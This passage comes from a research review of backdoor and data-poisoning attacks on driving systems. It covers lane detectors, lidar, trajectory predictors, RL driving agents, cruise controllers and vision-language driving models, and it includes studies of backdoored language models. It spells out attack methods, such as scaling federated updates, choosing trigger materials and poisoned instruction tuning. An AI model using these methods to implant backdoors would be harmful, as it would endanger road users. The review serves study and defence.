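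One reason, suggested by the toy example, may be that clean samples without the trigger do not push w in either direction, so adding more of them does not undo the effect of the poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues also found that putting many poisoned samples into one training step made each less effective, so they suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. The poisoning rate could still matter if training steadily shrinks unused weights, or if clean samples contain something similar to the trigger. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text did slowly weaken the backdoor.

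In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of a language model's training text without planting a trigger. They found that the general damage to the model grew with the poisoning rate, approximately as a power law. Clean data reduce this damage because they contradict the corrupted text, so a larger clean dataset can protect a model's general quality without protecting it from a backdoor.

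### Why 250 is not a threshold for driving models

A carmaker cannot assume that 250 poisoned images would be enough to implant a backdoor, or that fewer would be safe. The main experiment by Souly and colleagues used a simple backdoor, for which almost any gibberish counted as success, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more samples. A later experiment suggests that the number can differ considerably. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to take a hidden harmful action. The number of poisoned samples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but no attack succeeded with fewer than 750.

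A document also provides much more training signal than a labelled image. A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) in turn. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so each one gave the model hundreds of gibberish tokens to predict after the trigger. The label on an image of a stop sign may provide only one bounding box and one sign type.

The trigger phrase was identical each time, whereas a roadside object looks different depending on distance, viewing angle and light. A driving model might therefore need many varied examples to recognise the object reliably. Altering 250 consecutive video frames would not provide this variety, because at ten frames per second they cover only 25 seconds of driving.

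Other differences could help the attacker. Developers of vision models usually train on the same images many times, so each poisoned image can affect the weights repeatedly. They also often start from a pre-trained model that already recognises many objects, which might make a new trigger easier to learn. Researchers would need to vary the number of poisoned driving samples and the amount of clean data separately to find out how many poisoned samples an attacker needs.

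### Poisoned updates from a fleet

In federated learning, cars send back changes to their copies of a shared model instead of recordings. A server averages these changes and adds the result to the shared model:

new model = old model + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here uᵢ is the update from vehicle i and n is the number of vehicles. An attacker who controls one vehicle can train its copy of the model on poisoned data, but averaging reduces the effect on the shared model. Suppose 100 vehicles take part and training raises w to 8 in the attacker's copy. The other 99 vehicles have never recorded the trigger, so their updates leave w at zero, and w in the shared model rises to only 8/100 = 0.08.

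The attacker can compensate by multiplying the update by 100 before sending it. The average change in w is then 8, and the shared model contains the full backdoor after one round. The attacker needs to know roughly how many vehicles take part, and also needs the current model, which the server supplies. Abbasi and colleagues report that a single malicious participant can often defeat plain averaging this way.

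Peinemann and colleagues cite a proof that a participant who knows all the other updates can set the sum of all updates to any value. A vehicle would not normally know the other updates, but they tend to be small late in training, so an attacker can then get close to the sum it wants without knowing them.

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of any one participant. One rule caps the size of each update. If a single vehicle can change w by at most 1, the attacker adds no more than 0.01 per round and needs 400 rounds to reach w = 4, provided nothing reverses the change. Another rule takes the median of the updates for each weight. If 99 updates are zero and one is 800, the median is zero and the attack fails.

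These rules work less well when the attacker controls several vehicles. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that split a trigger among participants so that each update looks less suspicious. An attacker might also flood the network with fake vehicles, a Sybil attack that *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026) lists among the threats to communication between vehicles. In the toy example, the median fails once the attacker controls 51 of the 100 participants. Strong identity checks make it harder to add fake vehicles, but they do not stop someone who has taken over genuine ones.

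Robust aggregation can also discard legitimate information. If only five of the 100 vehicles have encountered a new type of sign, the median change for the weights that recognise it may be zero, in which case the shared model will not learn the sign. Cars in different countries and climates also send different updates, so a strict rule would reject some legitimate ones, and loosening it would let an attacker alter the model more. Some federated systems encrypt individual updates so that the server sees only their sum. This protects drivers' privacy, but the server then needs additional cryptographic methods to take a median or check the size of each update.

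## What has been shown against cameras and lidar?

Researchers have implanted backdoors in models that find lanes, detect objects, label the pixels of a road scene and interpret lidar data. Most of their tests are open-loop. The exception is lane detection, where a backdoored model also steered a real vehicle.

### Lane detection with two traffic cones

Han and colleagues tested both redrawn lane boundaries and their image-scaling method, using two traffic cones in an unusual arrangement as the trigger. Cones look natural on a road, but they did not find this arrangement in the common driving datasets they inspected, so ordinary roadworks should rarely activate the backdoor.

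The researchers trained four lane detectors, each using a different method, on TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 annotated highway images for training. SCNN classifies each pixel by whether it lies on a lane boundary. UltraFast selects the most likely boundary position in each row of the image, PolyLaneNet fits a polynomial curve, and LaneATT adjusts a set of candidate lines. Because the attacker does not know which detector the victim uses, the same poisoned images have to work on all four.

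These detectors output curves, so there is no wrong class to count. (This also defeats some backdoor detectors that scan a model class by class.) Han and colleagues therefore measured how far the trigger turns the predicted direction of travel:

α = arccos [ (PₛP_g · PₛP_t) / (‖PₛP_g‖ ‖PₛP_t‖) ]

Here Pₛ is the vehicle's position, P_g is the midpoint between the far ends of the true lane boundaries, and P_t is the corresponding midpoint for the predicted boundaries. A perfect detector has a rotation angle α of zero. Because the boundaries are points in the image, α measures error in the image, not the angle at which a car would steer.

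For the attack with redrawn boundaries, the researchers poisoned 20 to 100 of the training images, or 0.6 to 2.8%. They tested each detector on the same 50 images with and without the trigger. The table gives the average rotation angles.

| Detector | Backdoored, no trigger | Unpoisoned, with trigger | 20 poisoned images, with trigger | 100 poisoned images, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.8° | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
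| LaneATT | 0.6° | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.5° | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 2.7° | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Averaged over all poisoning rates, the error with the trigger cones present ranged from 18.5° for UltraFast to 25.7° for LaneATT. The cones barely affected unpoisoned detectors, so the backdoor caused the error. Twenty poisoned images already produced most of the effect, so the experiment did not find the smallest number that works.

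The image-scaling version, in which the annotations look correct, was about as effective. Han and colleagues built the poisoned images from 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends. If each pair of bends gave one poisoned image, the poisoning rate was again about 2.8%. The average error with the trigger was 21.3° to 34.9°, compared with 0.7° to 4.3° for unpoisoned detectors. The error on clean images changed by at most 0.2°.

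An average doesn't show how many images the attack failed on. The researchers looked through the test images for this second version and report that the attack worked on most of them. They also give a success rate of about 96% in the introduction, but they report the main results only as angles and don't explain what counted as a success.

Han and colleagues then tested the attack with real cones and two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller Weston unmanned ground vehicle, in a parking area and on an ordinary road. The Weston vehicle's backdoored lane detector identified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit trees at the roadside. The paper does not give the number of runs, so it does not show how often this would happen.

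### More natural triggers: BadLANE and DBALD

Cones pasted into the same position in many images can look suspicious. BadLANE, a 2024 attack, instead used mud-like patches in random places. It also used meta-learning, which prepares a model for varying conditions, to keep the trigger effective as the scene changes. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* that the patches still looked artificial. Their own attack, DBALD, uses a diffusion model to paint the trigger into the photograph.

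A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at each step. DBALD uses such a model to repaint a small patch of road with mud or a cone, so the new object matches the light and texture around it. Repainting can bend a nearby lane marking or leave a car incomplete, so DBALD adds two penalties, one for changes to the lane markings and one for changes to the rest of the scene.

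DBALD also chooses where to put the trigger by calculating how strongly each pixel influences a lane detector's loss and picking the patch of road with the most influence. For this, Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker has the training data and knows which model the victim will use, a stronger assumption than Han and colleagues make.

DBALD works better when the attacker knows which detector the target uses, but it also works without this knowledge. Against a detector called RESA, it succeeded 76.9% of the time when it used RESA itself to choose where to place the trigger, 71.5% when it used another detector, LaneATT, and 69.4% when it placed the trigger at random.

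Liao and colleagues tried to make lanes vanish, shift sideways or rotate. They measured success as the share of lanes that vanished, or the share of lane points that moved to within 20 pixels of the attacker's target position. They poisoned 10% of the training data and re-ran the earlier attacks for comparison. The results below are averages over the three aims on CULane, a dataset of mostly city traffic.

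| Detector | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, DBALD | Success, Han and colleagues' attack | Success, BadLANE | Success, DBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0% | 74.2% | 63.7% | 54.6% | 76.4% |
| ADNet | 85.5% | 82.4% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| SCNN | 69.8% | 68.8% | 67.1% | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| RESA | 79.0% | 77.4% | 69.1% | 68.9% | 73.4% |

The paper reports an average gain of 10.87 percentage points over earlier methods. The gain over the best earlier method for each detector was usually smaller, ranging from 3.2 to 12.7 points on CULane and from 0.8 to 17.3 points on TuSimple. On TuSimple's simpler highway scenes, BadLANE had already reached 89.5% against LaneATT, and DBALD reached 90.8%.

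DBALD's advantage in stealth was clearer. Software for detecting generated images flagged 59% of BadLANE's poisoned CULane images but only 2.7% of DBALD's. It also flagged only 2.6% of images with a clearly visible white square in the corner, so a low rate does not prove that a human annotator would miss the trigger.

Liao and colleagues also photographed real triggers on closed roads and tested the lane detector LaneATT on the photographs, but no vehicle acted on its output. The lane-shifting attack succeeded 57% of the time in 100 photographs with cones, taken by day and by night, and 62% of the time in 50 photographs with mud. In edited images, it succeeded about 74% of the time with either trigger.

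The trigger's apparent size probably matters on the road too. When the researchers reduced the painted patch's width from 40 pixels to 10, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 32%. An object's width in a camera image shrinks by the same factor when its distance from the camera quadruples.

### Hiding, inventing and relabelling objects

An object detector produces a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". An attacker can change this list in three ways for the training images that contain the trigger:

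- Deleting the box around a car with the trigger teaches the detector to hide such cars.
- Adding a box around empty road teaches it to invent an object.
- Changing the class teaches it to relabel one, as BadNets did with stop signs.

A hidden pedestrian could lead to a collision, while an invented car could make the vehicle brake for no reason.

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, so the attacker changes pixel labels instead of box labels. Earlier attacks on segmentation only made models label objects as background. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests four kinds of change on BDD100K, a driving dataset with 10,000 images labelled for segmentation. The attacker does not know the victim's model and designs the trigger on a substitute. The table shows the share of targeted pixels that received the false label.

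| Change | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car becomes person | 93.5% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| Car becomes road | 94.3% | 93.3% | 91.0% |
| Road becomes car | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Pavement becomes road | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.5% |

These figures match the paper's results for a poisoning rate of 20%. At 5%, the attack still had an 88% success rate in making ConvNeXt-T label cars as road. Zhang and colleagues re-ran three earlier attacks on the same model, and the best reached 83%.

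A success rate of 94% does not mean that 94% of cars disappeared. The model might have erased most of every car, leaving a few pixels from which the planner could still detect an obstacle, or it might have erased some cars completely and left others almost intact.

The backdoor also worked better on some objects than on others. When the attacker tried to make the model label objects as road, the success rate was 94% for cars, 75% for pedestrians, 41% for riders and 1% for trains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate for trains to how few the dataset contains. Placing the trigger beside a car instead of at its centre reduced the success rate from 94% to 70%, which would make the attack harder for someone who cannot touch the car.

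Some of the backdoors were more selective. One made the model miss only the car that carried the trigger, with a success rate of 91%. Another, with a success rate of 92%, required both the trigger and a red car, so a developer who tested the right trigger on a blue car would not discover it.

The effect on clean images depended on the model. Zhang and colleagues measured it by mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes. ConvNeXt-T scored 63.2% without poisoning and 62.6 to 63.1% with a backdoor. PSPNet fell from 58.9% to as low as 49.1%. A developer with an unpoisoned PSPNet for reference would probably notice a loss of nearly ten points, although the researchers describe the scores as comparable.

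All of these tests used digitally altered images. Zhang and colleagues discuss how someone could print the trigger and place it near a road, but did not try it.

### Why digital triggers fail against real lidar

A lidar sends out pulses of infrared light and records their echoes as points in space, often with each echo's intensity. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, explain that these points are sparse and unevenly spread. If no echo returns from an object, the lidar treats the space as empty. Detectors such as VoxelNet, SECOND and PointPillars use the points to place three-dimensional boxes around objects.

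Someone who poisons a lidar dataset can add points with any position and intensity, but the echoes from a real object depend on its material, its distance and the angle at which the light hits it. Polished metal, for example, reflects most of the light away from the sensor unless the beam hits it almost head-on. A model that has learned an unrealistic pattern may therefore not respond to the physical trigger object.

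*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attacks' difficulty in making a lidar trigger both reliable and hard to notice. A 2022 attack by Yan Zhang and others used large objects, such as a ball on a car's roof, which return plenty of points but are easy to notice. BadLiDet (2023) used small hand-made clusters of points, which return too few echoes to be reliable. BadFusion (2024) avoided the problem by putting its trigger in the camera image of a model that combines camera and lidar data.

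For MOBA, short for "material-oriented backdoor attack", Chaturvedi and colleagues began by scoring candidate materials on mirror-like and diffuse reflection, giving diffuse reflection four times as much weight. A rough, matt surface scatters light in many directions, so some of it reaches the sensor from almost any angle. They chose a matt coating that, by their calculation, reflects about nine times as much diffuse light as aluminium.

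Next, they simulated the echoes for the training data with the Oren–Nayar model, a standard formula for light reflected from rough surfaces. The formula requires the angles of the incoming and reflected light, which the attacker does not know in advance. Chaturvedi and colleagues averaged over all possible angles, which leaves:

R ≈ (ρ/π) × (A + 4B/(3π))

Here R is the simulated reflectance, ρ is the material's diffuse reflectance, and A and B depend only on surface roughness. The simulation also puts fewer points on the trigger as distance increases, as a real lidar would.

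### What MOBA achieved

Chaturvedi and colleagues added the simulated trigger to about 557 (15%) of the 3,712 training samples from KITTI, a public driving dataset. In the main experiment, they also shrank the labelled box around each car that carried the trigger. They then attached a coated plate, disguised as an ordinary car sticker, to a real vehicle and recorded about 500 camera and lidar samples at different distances and angles. They ran the detectors on these recordings, and no vehicle acted on the results.

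| Model | Sensors | MOBA | Earlier attacks, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | Lidar | 93.9% | 49.7% (BadLiDet), 43.3% (2022 attack) |
| SECOND | Lidar | 94.0% | 40.2% (BadLiDet), 34.3% (2022 attack) |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 90.2% | 46.2% (BadLiDet), 39.5% (2022 attack) |
| MVX-Net | Camera and lidar | 95.9% | 63.3% (BadFusion) |

The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the average of the four MOBA results. For this attack, the paper defines success as the proportion by which the box shrinks, so the figure does not mean that 93.5% of cars disappeared.

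The numbers look more like a count of successful samples. VoxelNet's 93.87% matches 46 of 49, and its results from the left, straight ahead and the right match 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28, which add up to 46 of 49. If this reading is correct, the result is based on about 50 samples instead of 500, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 98%.

On MVX-Net, the attack succeeded in 95.9% of cases with modelled intensities and 91.8% with random ones. That would be a difference of only two samples out of 49, too few to show clearly how much the reflectance model contributed. Its contribution was much clearer on SECOND and PointPillars, where success fell to 57% and 53% without the modelled intensities.

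The material also made a large difference. On MVX-Net, copper reached 78%, printed paper 46 to 51% and aluminium 37%, against 95.9% for the chosen coating. The researchers' score had correctly ranked the coating first, but put aluminium second and paper last.

Chaturvedi and colleagues report that the lidar-only models had a mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, of about 90% on clean data. They do not give the figure for unpoisoned detectors alongside it, so it is unclear how much the backdoor lowers detection quality on clean data.

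To test sensor fusion, the researchers poisoned the training data of MVX-Net, which uses both camera and lidar. They changed the lidar data and the box labels but left the camera images unaltered, and the model still learned to shrink the box around a car. Making the car disappear was harder, with a success rate of 58%. The attack was also weaker at a lower poisoning rate. With 5% of the samples poisoned, or about 186, shrinking the box succeeded in 65% of cases on MVX-Net and 70% on VoxelNet. The fusion results come from one model, so they do not settle whether fusion would protect a car on the road.

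### Which figures can be compared?

| Study | Poisoning rate | Effect on clean accuracy | Result with trigger | Test data | Did a vehicle move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, redrawn boundaries | 0.6–2.8% | Almost none | Average error of 18.5–25.7° | 50 images | Yes, number of runs not given |
| Liao and colleagues, CULane | 10% | Loss of 0.8–3.1 points | 66.5–76.4% of lanes or lane points | CULane test images; 150 photographs in a separate test | No |
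| Zhang and colleagues | 20% | Loss of 0.1–9.8 points | 90.5–98.4% of pixels | BDD100K images | No |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, shrinking boxes | 15% | Not clear | 90.2–95.9% | About 500 recorded samples, possibly 50 per result | No |

The results with the trigger cannot be ranked across studies because the studies use different measures. Some report an angle, which cannot be converted into a success rate, and others count pixels, lane points or boxes. The attacker's aim also matters. On the same model, MOBA's success rate was 96% for shrinking a car's box and 58% for removing the car. The poisoning rates also correspond to different numbers of samples. Liao and colleagues give 177 images as 1% of their CULane training data, so their 10% was about 1,770 images, while Han and colleagues never used more than 100 images for the redrawn boundaries.

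Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the researchers trained the same models on the same data. However, Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced the triggers of all three earlier attacks with their own rectangular one, so the low scores measure how well those methods work with MOBA's trigger, not how well a large ball on a car's roof would have worked.

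## What has been shown against models that predict traffic, plan and control?

Objects or materials that the sensors detect, such as cones, mud or a coated plate, trigger backdoors in camera and lidar models. Models later in the driving system use the positions and speeds of other road users, so the way another car moves can be the trigger. An attacker in an ordinary car could activate such a backdoor without altering an image or leaving an object at the roadside. Lighting and viewing angle matter less, but the attacker has to drive near the victim and perform the manoeuvre accurately enough to activate the backdoor.

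### Changing the predicted path of another car

A trajectory predictor uses the recent movements of nearby road users and a map of the lanes. On nuScenes, a common driving dataset, it receives two seconds of movement and predicts the next six.

In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) use the car closest to the automated vehicle as the attacker's car. They shift its past positions slightly, using a substitute model to find the shifts that cause the largest prediction errors. A simple model of vehicle motion keeps the altered path one that a real car could drive. They then choose a false future trajectory for this car, such as a turn towards the automated vehicle.

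On a straight road, an annotator would notice that this turn is wrong. The researchers therefore bend the lanes on the map until the false future path stays on the road and points along its lane. They choose the bends by gradient matching, so that training on these scenes teaches the model to mispredict after the trigger. They note that the triggering movement is then not directly visible in the training data.

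A predicted path, like a lane curve, doesn't belong to a class, so an attack's success can't be measured by counting misclassifications. *DTP-Attack* (2026), which presents a method for fooling untampered predictors, points out the same difficulty. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues run a clean and a backdoored model on the same scene and compare their errors, measured as the average distance between predicted and recorded positions. With the trigger, the attack succeeds if the backdoored model's error is more than 1 metre larger than the clean model's. They chose this limit because a 1.7-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre to spare on each side. Without the trigger, the backdoored model's prediction counts as correct if its error exceeds the clean model's by less than 0.5 metres.

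The table shows results at a 5% poisoning rate. Where the researchers tried several substitute models, the table lists the one with the highest success rate.

| Predictor | Error, clean model | Error, backdoored, no trigger | Error, backdoored, with trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred | 1.22 m | 1.47 m | 2.98 m | 89.1% | 77.0% |
| PGP | 0.94 m | 1.06 m | 2.67 m | 91.0% | 74.2% |
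| HiVT | 0.66 m | 0.75 m | 3.67 m | 95.3% | 91.1% |
| TNT | 0.95 m | 1.14 m | 3.61 m | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| LaneGCN | 0.71 m | 1.12 m | 2.92 m | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| MMTransformer | 0.70 m | 1.49 m | 3.05 m | 82.4% | 80.0% |

The backdoor was well hidden in HiVT, but MMTransformer's error on normal inputs more than doubled, which a developer would probably notice. The last four predictors were trained on Argoverse, which has about 206,000 training scenes, so poisoning 5% means altering roughly 10,000 of them. An attack counts as a success if the prediction is off by more than 1 metre in any direction, even if the model does not predict the attacker's chosen turn. The tests were open-loop, so no planner reacted to the wrong predictions.

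The paper reports that the attack's success rate rises with the poisoning rate and with the number of attacking cars. However, the 16 success rates it gives for one to four cars are identical to the 16 it gives for poisoning rates of 5 to 50%. At least one set is probably a mistake, so neither trend is reliable.

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues compared different kinds of movement as backdoor triggers on a predictor called Autobot. A car in a fixed position made a poor trigger because the dataset contains many cars in that position with normal traffic around them. Braking at a random position was also hard for the model to learn. With 30% of the scenes poisoned, the error on clean scenes rose from 3.5 metres to more than 5.

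Triggers that combined a manoeuvre with a position worked much better, and altering 5% of the data was enough. The attack worked even when the trigger car braked behind the car whose path the model was predicting, where it should have had little influence. This study also measured how close the prediction came to the attacker's chosen path, so it shows more control over the model than a general increase in error would.

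### Early work on traffic control

*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) used a traffic simulator to test backdoors in an automated car that had learned by reinforcement learning to smooth out traffic jams on a circular road. The triggers were particular combinations of the surrounding cars' speeds and positions. One backdoor made the car bring back the stop-and-go waves, and another made it crash into the car in front. Without the trigger, the backdoored models lost at most 1% of their usual reward.

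*BACKDOORL* (2021) used an opponent's actions as the backdoor trigger in competitive reinforcement learning. *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attack on traffic lights, in which someone adds false bursts of traffic to a signal controller's training data and labels them as free-flowing. Fake messages that reproduced the bursts would later make the controller shorten a green light and cause a queue. Yang and colleagues write that such backdoors are known only from academic research.

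### A manoeuvre as the trigger for a driving agent

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that control the steering and throttle directly. Offline reinforcement learning trains these models, called agents, on recorded drives, each a sequence of situations, actions and rewards. The attacker, for example a dishonest annotation company, adds drives in which other cars perform a manoeuvre that serves as the trigger. The attacker also changes the agent's recorded action in these drives to a sudden left turn or hard braking, and sets the reward so that the agent learns to repeat it.

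Writing out every position of several cars by hand would be slow. Chen and colleagues instead describe the manoeuvre in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. It has an operator F for "at some time in this period" and an operator G for "throughout this period". From these they build three conditions:

- Reach: F(car is in region R)
- Avoid: G(car is not in region R)
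- Stay: G(car is in region R)

A manoeuvre in which two cars pass the victim together, one on each side, is described as "car A reaches the region ahead on the left during this period, and car B reaches the region ahead on the right during the same period". Software scores each simulated drive against this description. A positive score means that the cars performed the manoeuvre, and a negative score shows how far they were from doing so. If the score isn't positive, the software changes the cars' starting positions and speeds and tries again.

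An agent that trains only on these drives learns too broad a trigger. One car passing looks much like two, so the agent also turns left when a single car passes. The researchers therefore add near-miss drives, in which the manoeuvre is similar but incomplete and the agent's recorded action is correct. Near-misses made the agent fail in 78 to 100% of runs when its training data lacked near-miss drives, compared with at most 13% when the data included them. If the near-misses are too similar to the trigger, the agent becomes less likely to respond to the real one.

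The researchers used a poisoning rate of 10% and added an equal number of near-miss drives, so the attacker supplied about twice as much data as the rate covers. They tested five agents in closed loop in the MetaDrive simulator. BC copies the recorded actions, BC-safe copies only drives with a good safety record, and the other three also learn from rewards. The table shows how often each backdoored agent failed to reach its destination.

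| Agent | Easy roads, no trigger | Easy roads, trigger | Hard roads, no trigger | Hard roads, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 33% | 90% | 35% | 31% |
| BC-safe | 35% | 92% | 36% | 71% |
| BCQ | 0% | 69% | 37% | 78% |
| CDT | 15% | 73% | 34% | 65% |
| COptiDICE | 0% | 100% | 33% | 100% |

COptiDICE was the most vulnerable. BC on hard roads failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it, but the trigger still increased its average distance from a clean agent's path more than tenfold. BC-safe's safety filter helped little because the poisoned drives had good safety records. Some backdoors also made ordinary driving worse. On hard roads, the backdoored BCQ agent failed in 37% of runs without the trigger, while an unpoisoned one never failed.

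More complicated manoeuvres were harder to implant. When one car had to brake while another overtook, COptiDICE's failure rate was 90% on easy roads and 56% on hard ones. Chen and colleagues also could not limit the trigger to one speed. A backdoor meant for cars passing at 60 mph responded at speeds from 25 to 80 mph.

One of the triggers, two cars passing the vehicle at the same time, occurred in 0.13% of passing events in recordings of US traffic from 2005 and 2006. A single car would rarely meet this trigger, but a fleet that other cars pass 100,000 times a day would meet it by chance about 130 times. Such a backdoor could cause crashes without an attacker present, and the crashes might reveal it.

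The agents received ready-made information about their surroundings instead of raw sensor data, and no real vehicle was used. A real system would first have to detect and track both cars correctly. Planners built on language or world models take in different information, so these results do not directly apply to them.

### Poisoning the tuning of a simple controller

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, show that poisoned data can also affect simple feedback controllers. A PID controller, the most common kind, uses three adjustable numbers:

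command = K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of the error

In adaptive cruise control, the error is the difference between the actual and the desired gap to the car ahead. LQR, the other type of controller tested, multiplies several measurements by weights that balance accuracy against control effort. Engineers can calculate the numbers for both controllers from recorded drives.

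A formula this simple cannot learn to recognise a sticker, but it can overreact to a rhythm. When the car ahead repeatedly speeds up and slows down, the following car copies the changes, and its own swings may be larger or smaller. The ratio between them is the gain, which depends on the frequency of the changes. The largest gain at any frequency is the controller's H∞ norm:

‖G‖∞ = max over all frequencies ω of gain(ω)

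The attacker adds small errors to the recorded drives, calculated so that tuning produces a controller with a high peak gain. The attacker limits the size and number of errors to help hide them, and rejects any controller that would make the car unstable. The attacker needs a model of how the car moves and must know the tuning method. In one lane-keeping test, changing a tenth of the data by at most 0.1% of the largest recorded value raised the peak gain from 1 to about 2.5.

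**Cruise control.** In the CARLA driving simulator, an attacker drove ahead of an ordinary car, and the victim followed behind it. The attacker sped up and slowed down at a chosen frequency, and the ordinary car passed this rhythm on to the victim. In one run at 72 km/h, the victim hit the ordinary car after about 12 seconds, while the attacker drove on undamaged.

When the attacker's maximum acceleration was 3.5 to 5 m/s², every attack caused a crash with either backdoored controller, PID or LQR. With gentler manoeuvres of up to 3 m/s², the attack succeeded in 33% of cases against PID and 78% against LQR. Clean controllers never crashed. The victim car followed at 15 or 20 metres, and 15 metres at 72 km/h is a gap of only 0.75 seconds. The car also had no separate collision-avoidance system, so the 100% figure does not apply to a car with working emergency braking.

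The attack also worked on small robot cars moving at 1 m/s. Speed changes of 0.5 m/s or more always crashed the backdoored robot and never crashed the clean one, but Burbano and colleagues ran only three experiments per attack.

**Lane keeping.** The trigger was a series of patches on the road that made the measured lane centre swing from side to side. With a backdoored PID controller, the car crossed the line by 62% of its width, or about 1.3 metres. With LQR, it crossed by 43% of its width. The clean car did not cross the line, but the patches affected it too, because the researchers had chosen a disturbance just strong enough to make it touch the line. The comparison therefore shows how much the backdoor added to that effect.

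### Finding and limiting the amplification

Burbano and colleagues tested whether Acero, a falsification tool that searches for manoeuvres that make an automated car crash, would find the cruise-control backdoor. It found one crash in 30 runs with the PID controller and none in 30 with the LQR controller. At each step, Acero picks the action that brings the cars closest to a collision. The trigger requires the gap between them to grow first, so this search tends to miss it. A tool that plans further ahead might do better. Engineers can also calculate a simple controller's gain at every frequency and look for an unexpected peak, but they cannot check every manoeuvre that might trigger a backdoor in a neural network.

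One proposed defence, regularisation, adds a penalty during tuning to discourage extreme values. The table shows the lowest peak gain the researchers reached with different penalties, converted from decibels.

| Backdoored controller | Peak gain, no penalty | Peak gain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PID, cruise control | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| PID, lane keeping | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LQR, cruise control | 5.2 | 5.2 |
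| LQR, lane keeping | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The penalty did not help the LQR cruise controller because it acts on intermediate values in the calculation, not on the final weights. In the PID controller, it acts directly on the three gains, but too strong a penalty pushes them towards zero, so the controller hardly reacts.

For LQR, the researchers therefore developed a defence that limits the peak gain itself. It assumes that the true data differ from the received data by no more than ε at any point, and looks for the best controller K that meets this condition:

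‖G‖∞ < γ for every possible change to the data of size ε or less

Here γ is the highest gain the developer will accept. A computer cannot check the infinitely many possible changes one by one. The matrix S-lemma, a result from control theory, replaces those checks with a single condition that standard software can solve. In the cruise-control test, the resulting controller responded to different frequencies almost as a clean one would, and in several simulations the attacker could not cause crashes.

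The guarantee holds only if the developer chooses ε at least as large as the attacker's changes. A larger ε covers stronger attacks, but the controller then has to satisfy the limit for a wider range of possible vehicle behaviour, which may make it less responsive in normal driving.

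## What changes when a vision-language model or world model does the driving?

The planners and controllers attacked so far worked from positions, speeds and maps. Some newer driving systems instead use large models that take camera images and text, or that predict how a video will continue. These models give an attacker new kinds of trigger, such as the wording of a question, and new places to hide triggers.

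A vision-language model takes images and a question as input and answers in text. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes hybrid systems in which such a model makes high-level decisions, such as when to merge in heavy traffic. A conventional planner, which runs much more often, turns each decision into precise control signals.

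A vision-language-action model outputs the vehicle's movement directly instead of giving written advice. Carmakers can already get models of this general kind from outside the company, such as the openly released Alpamayo models.

A video world model predicts what the camera will see next. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a design in which the model also produces an internal representation of the predicted future. A separate action module uses this representation to choose waypoints, the points the car should drive through.

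| Model | Input | Output | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | Images and a question | Advice in text | A planner turns it into a path and speed |
| Vision-language-action model | Images and an instruction | A movement | A controller carries it out |
| Video world model | Recent camera frames | Predicted frames and their internal representation | An action module chooses waypoints |

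### Everyday objects as triggers: BadVLMDriver

Ni and colleagues' BadVLMDriver attack assumes that a carmaker gets its vision-language model from a malicious supplier who controls the training. The researchers took 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes and used an image-editing model to add an object, such as a balloon or a football. The clean model suggested a safe action for each edited image, and a second language model rewrote the answer to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on pairs of questions and rewritten answers, a method called poisoned instruction tuning.

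The training set also contained each image without the object, paired with the clean model's answer. When the researchers left these out, the model gave the dangerous advice on 96 to 100% of ordinary images. The near-miss drives in the attack by Chen and colleagues served a similar purpose. The model also gave dangerous advice on 35 to 83% of ordinary images when every poisoned answer used the same sentence.

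Ni and colleagues tested five objects on another 1,000 nuScenes images, again adding the objects digitally. The attack succeeded 58 to 90% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 57 to 79% on MiniGPT-4. The models gave the dangerous advice on at most 3.7% of images without the object. LLaVA-1.5's scores on two general image-question benchmarks fell by no more than about 0.4 points, so these benchmarks would not have exposed the backdoor.

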